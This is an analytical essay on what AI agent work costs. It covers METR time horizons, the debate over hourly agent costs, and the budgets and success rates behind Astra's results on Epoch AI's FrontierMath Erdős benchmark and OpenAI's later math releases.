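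The budget needed for reliable success seems to grow faster than the minimum. AISI estimates that the best models succeed 80 per cent of the time on cyber tasks of up to about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and of up to about 14 hours with 50 million. Tasks seven times as long therefore took 20 times the tokens. If token use grows as a power of task length, the exponent is about 1.5. Two budgets are too few to distinguish a power law from an exponential, but under a pure power law with an exponent of 1 or less, 20 times the tokens would have been enough for tasks at least 20 times as long.

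### What an hour of agent work costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether agents were becoming more expensive for each hour of human work they replace. He calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50 per cent horizon by the length of that horizon. If horizons and total costs both triple, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, part of METR's trend comes from higher spending, and the newest abilities will be too expensive to use when they first appear.

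METR could not answer the question from its bills, because it runs each agent until its performance stops improving, and sometimes long after that. Ord instead used a METR chart that plots the time horizon each model reaches against the money spent. He found each model's lowest hourly cost on the chart, which was about $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

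Costs were much higher near the limit of each model's ability. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve flattened, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The cost of an attempt therefore rose from about $10 to $240, a 25-fold increase for tasks less than three times as long. Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest point and where the curve flattened. Ord concludes that METR's trend comes partly from unsustainable increases in computation, and that practical use will fall further and further behind it.

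Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, disagrees. It finds that agents have not become more expensive relative to human labour, and that capping their spending barely slows the growth in time horizons. A longer task also costs more when a person does it, so a larger bill isn't worrying in itself. Suppose one agent spends $10 on a one-hour task and its successor spends $80 on an eight-hour task. The bill has grown eightfold, but if a person is paid $120 an hour, both agents cost about 8 per cent as much as a person. If the successor needed $960, it would cost as much as a person, and further progress of this kind would soon be useless to employers.

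The two definitions are closely related. Dividing Ord's hourly cost by a human wage gives cost relative to human labour, so o3 ranged from a third of the human cost at its cheapest point to almost three times that cost at its limit. If the wage is the same for every task, the two measures rise and fall together, so the disagreement must come from which models each side compares and which point on the cost curve it uses.

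Ord's evidence comes from a few curves on one chart. He notes that METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from o1's prices, so their true costs could be several times lower. These models include the most expensive ones on the chart, and where they fall strongly influences the trend. In a later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars, longer horizons still go with higher token use, but the gap between OpenAI's models and the rest is smaller.

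A spending cap is a better test in one respect, because nobody has to decide where a curve becomes flat. If heavier spending had produced most of the growth in horizons, a cap should have held back the newer models far more than the older ones. But the result depends on whether the cap is a fixed amount, which gives a 20-hour task no more than a one-hour task, or a share of human cost, which grows with the task. In AISI's cyber results for models released over the past year, the length of task that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time grew about 60 per cent faster with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A fixed token limit therefore slowed the measured trend on cyber tasks, though a limit that rises with human cost might not.

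Neither measure includes everything an employer would pay for. At the 50 per cent horizon, half of the attempts fail. METR describes cost-of-pass, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, which would raise the figure for GPT-5's two-hour tasks from $240 per attempt to $480 per success. Somebody also has to check which attempts succeeded. METR's tasks are scored automatically, but many jobs aren't. If a person needs five minutes to check each attempt, an agent with a one-hour half-life would require about 85 hours of checking per success on a 10-hour task. At $120 an hour, the checking alone would cost over $10,000, compared with $1,200 for having a person do the task.

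METR (2026) has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget beyond which people achieve more than agents for the same money. Agents usually make fast progress at first and then slow down, while people continue to improve, so agents tend to do better than people only on small budgets. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that individual models outperformed people on budgets up to the low thousands of dollars, while the total human effort on the contest was worth an estimated $250,000. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the horizon may already be higher for their successors.

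## Open Erdős problems under a fixed budget

METR can compare agents with people because people have completed the same tasks. An open mathematical problem has no known solution, so nobody knows how long a solution would be or whether one exists. But a proof checker can still check each attempt, so researchers can study how much search it takes to find a solution without the errors of an imperfect verifier.

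Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them on a website, which listed 1,217 problems in late summer 2026, 652 of them unsolved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Bloom picked from the unsolved ones as especially interesting and difficult. He chose only conjectures whose solution, if a person found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The conjectures are not fully independent, since seven concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, and three give rival answers to one question about colouring the plane.

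*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test in which a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time, and no help from people. It has no internet access, but it can use computer algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate program checks that the submission proves exactly the given statement and adds no assumptions.

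A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. It disproved conjecture 74 for $218 in 15 hours and proved conjecture 126 for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

The $300 limit did not work as intended for Astra. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged Astra's tokens at the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the real price was about twice as high. Attempts that stopped at an apparent $300 had cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and counted only the resolutions that came to $300 or less. This removed a third success, a disproof of conjecture 1 that had cost $405.

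The correction doesn't affect the failures, since an attempt that failed with $550 would also have failed if it had stopped at $300. But when Astra had actually spent $300, its budget tool showed about $140 still available, and it might have worked differently with the correct balance.

### Five resolutions for $220,000

Epoch AI also ran Astra many more times on the same conjectures, with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all attempts, including the benchmark run, Astra resolved five conjectures.

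| Conjecture | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of two numbers | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
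| 571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given smaller graph | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, with two to five attempts at each. The remaining seven conjectures had only one completed attempt each.

The total cost was over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The $20,000 figure seems to be based on the intended $300 per failure. At real prices, the benchmark run cost about $37,000 and produced three resolutions, including the disqualified one. The remaining $180,000 or so produced two more.

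The 14 successful attempts together cost about $4,600, or 2 per cent of the total. Nearly all the money went on failed attempts, so the cost of a solution depends mostly on how many attempts fail before one succeeds.

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a resolution at roughly $10,000, which is $300 divided by the success rate of 3 per cent. This is an average over the whole list, and success rates vary so much between conjectures that $10,000 may not buy a proof of a particular one. Ten of the 14 successes were on conjectures 74 and 126, which Astra resolved every time. As in repeated sampling on ordinary benchmarks, average returns diminish because the easier problems are solved first.

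A few failures on a single conjecture are weak evidence about Astra's chance of resolving it. If Astra had a one in three chance on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row 30 per cent of the time. At the usual 95 per cent level, three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63 per cent, and five failures with a rate as high as 45 per cent.

Pooling the 172 failures gives more information about Astra's chance of success per attempt. If that chance were 5 per cent for all 56 conjectures, every attempt would fail only about once in 7,000 times. If it were 1 per cent, they would all fail 18 per cent of the time. The chance may also differ between conjectures. Seven conjectures with a 10 per cent chance per attempt would all remain unsolved after three attempts each about 11 per cent of the time, so a few more may have been within Astra's reach.

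These data can't show whether the remaining conjectures are impossible for Astra or only expensive. Ruling out a success rate of one in a thousand on a single conjecture would take about 3,000 failed attempts, which would cost over $3 million at the average of roughly $1,100 per attempt.

They don't provide a scaling curve either. The budget, the agent's set-up and the number of attempts all varied, so it's unclear whether conjecture 548 was resolved because of a bigger budget or a lucky start. The two disproofs of conjecture 1 appear to use essentially the same argument, yet one cost more than three times as much as the other. A scaling curve would need equal numbers of attempts on every conjecture at several fixed budgets, and Adamczewski and Bloom call for such a study.

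### Short proofs of old conjectures

At least one of Astra's proofs, that of Conjecture 548, is not a long chain of dependent steps. Erdős and Vera Sós proposed the conjecture in 1962. It states that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree (a connected graph without cycles) with k points, provided n is at least k. Mathematicians had already proved many special cases.

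Astra's proof counts one quantity in two ways. For every possible ordering of the n points, it counts the points joined by an edge to the first point, then adds up these counts. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orderings, and the numbers of neighbours add up to twice the number of edges m, so the total is 2m(n − 1)!. Induction shows that if some tree with k points is missing from the graph, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. In that case m is at most (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more edges contains every tree with k points.

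The difficulty evidently lay in thinking of what to count rather than in carrying out a long argument. Finding a single idea that comes once in a thousand attempts takes about as many attempts as completing an argument of 66 steps that each succeed nine times in ten. A long-standing open problem may therefore have a short solution that takes a great many attempts to find, so its age is weak evidence of its depth.

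Many earlier AI successes were easier to explain. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* says the Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026 were generally regarded as relatively easy. One had already appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. Bloom also says that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques. He makes exceptions for three famous problems, including the unit-distance problem, which an OpenAI model settled in May.

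Mathematicians had worked on several of Astra's five conjectures for decades, so "overlooked" describes the problems poorly. Conjecture 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". But people may still have overlooked a simple argument. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods. They say it will take time to judge how much is new, especially in the proof of conjecture 571, which Bloom considers the most difficult of the five.

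Some conjectures may also have been easier because they can be solved in several ways. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the four proofs of conjecture 126, and three among the six disproofs of conjecture 74.

### What formalisation adds to the cost

Astra had to write its proofs in Lean, which can be harder than finding them. A human-style proof can cite a known theorem in one line, but if the theorem is missing from Lean's library, the model has to prove it too. The solution to the unit-distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI.

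*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised the main results of two research papers on Erdős problems in about 27,000 lines in total. But Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

Epoch AI's benchmark may therefore understate how many conjectures Astra can solve. It also favours conjectures with elementary solutions, which rely less on missing theorems. Bloom describes the arguments for conjectures 74 and 126 as elementary and the proof of conjecture 548 as short, so the results are weak evidence of whether Astra can find proofs that depend on a large body of modern theory.

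A false proof is very unlikely to pass if the Lean statement matches the original conjecture. An AI system translated 18 of the 68 statements and Bloom reviewed the translations, but Epoch AI was still seeking further expert review when it announced the benchmark.

### Successes without a denominator

Epoch AI built the benchmark partly in response to a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao. In a 2026 lecture, he pointed out that AI developers announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose their costs or how much people helped. Without a list of the problems they tried, nobody can calculate a success rate.

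One earlier project published such a list. Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a proof-search agent, AlphaProof Nexus, on all 353 Erdős statements then in a public Lean library. It resolved nine, or 2.5 per cent, which is close to Astra's 3 per cent, but the two lists differ greatly in difficulty. The 353 statements were chosen only because someone had formalised them, and they included parts and variants of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the nine belonged to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four.

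The choice of problems can change the result more than the choice of model does. *OEIS Open* (2026), an earlier benchmark by Adamczewski, uses 492 open conjectures of uncertain importance about number sequences. GPT-5.5 resolved 26 per cent of them with a limit of $50 each, but none of Bloom's 68 problems with a limit of $300. AlphaProof Nexus spent about $10 per sequence conjecture it resolved, by its developers' estimate.

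Even a published ratio can mislead. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses another project, which screened 700 Erdős problems labelled "open" and reported 13 results. The 13 included solutions that the AI had found in the literature, and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were really open. A similar mistake embarrassed OpenAI in October 2025. Its then vice president of science claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions.

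OpenAI announced much stronger results on 1 August 2026. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of Astra solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems, including three by Erdős. People used the model to turn its arguments into papers, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, or about $200 per result. Willison read an apparently different version of the claim as less than $2,000 per result. Either way, the figure covers only successful searches. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems, but OpenAI did not say how many or what they cost.

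In Epoch AI's data, the cheapest successful attempts at Astra's five conjectures cost about $1,600 in total. If Epoch AI had announced only those, its results would have looked about 140 times cheaper than they were. The same factor may not apply to OpenAI's ten results, because OpenAI may have had a better way to pick problems or a higher success rate. Even so, a mathematician can't use the $2,000 figure to budget for the next problem.

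The Lean proofs also left open some questions about the August results. The day after the announcement, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that none of the ten had been peer reviewed and that mathematicians still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the original problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. This contradicts OpenAI's initial claim that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Reusing recent ideas doesn't make the proofs wrong, but it may mean that other researchers had already taken some of the hard steps.

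### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release. Astra solved five of the 17, so others must have found the first known solutions to the remaining 12. Astra had failed two or more times on at least five of those 12.

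OpenAI disclosed more this time than in August, but not enough to work out how much compute a solution takes. It gave the model about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI hasn't published the compute for individual problems or the full prompts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose both the prompts and the compute.

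The number of failures is only roughly known. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9 per cent, but a family can contain several results, and some results are progress rather than full solutions. OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out.

It also hasn't published how long the failures took. If each failed problem also took three hours, the total would be about 32 hours for each family of results. Failed attempts usually run longer than successful ones, as they did in Epoch AI's tests, so the real figure could be much higher.

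Only some of the results have been formalised in Lean. Hindustan Times reports Lean code for 127 of the 372 solved problems, about a third, while Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the formalised share of the main results at about 42 per cent. OpenAI has been adding Lean proofs, which may explain the difference. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. It says some results without Lean proofs could contain further issues. Mathematicians will need years to work through all the papers, some of which are more than 100 pages long.

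### A better model or more attempts?

The benchmark run is the cleanest evidence that the model matters. Astra resolved conjectures 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, always for less than $300, and the other four models failed on both. This consistency matters because a score of two against zero out of 68 would be weak evidence if success were random, since a model with Astra's average success rate would score zero about 13 per cent of the time. If GPT-5.6 Sol had an 80 per cent chance on each of the two conjectures, it would have failed on both only 4 per cent of the time. A smaller compute budget doesn't explain its failures, because it could buy about twice as many tokens as Astra for $300.

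The October results point in the same direction. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American a single agent responding to a single prompt had produced nearly all of them. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars. If OpenAI's account of the October results is right, the new model resolved in one run some conjectures on which Astra had failed repeatedly. But "a single prompt" doesn't rule out sending the same prompt many times and keeping the best answer. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results.

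Several differences also confound the comparison with Astra. Epoch AI's $300 had to cover a Lean proof, whereas OpenAI counted many results without one. OpenAI may also have used a better prompt. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a line telling the model to fully resolve the problem even if it is open, which might stop a model from giving up early.

Some older models may have been able to solve more of these problems than they were given. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that, after the August announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable both proved one of its main results, the existence of non-sofic groups. One commenter on the October release said that agents built on Claude Opus 5.5, Astra and Sol had already solved some of its problems.

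This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people learn from an announcement which of many open problems are within reach and whether to look for a proof or a disproof. Someone who then tries an older model on those problems avoids most of the failures that came before the first solution.

More attempts with Astra might have produced some of the same gains. Suppose Astra had a 2 per cent chance of resolving a conjecture and the new model has a 50 per cent chance. Astra would need 34 attempts to match that chance, costing about $38,000. Epoch AI made at most five attempts at any conjecture it failed to resolve, so it would probably have missed that Astra could resolve this one. But if Astra's chance were one in a million, it would need about 700,000 attempts, costing over $700 million.

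A better model, rather than repeated attempts, probably explains most of the progress from August to October, because the older models failed even where Astra always succeeded, and OpenAI reports only a few hours of computation per result. To find out how much of the progress repeated attempts could have matched, researchers would have to give Astra 30 or 40 attempts at each newly solved conjecture, without access to the published solutions, and run the new model on all 68 conjectures under Epoch AI's rules.
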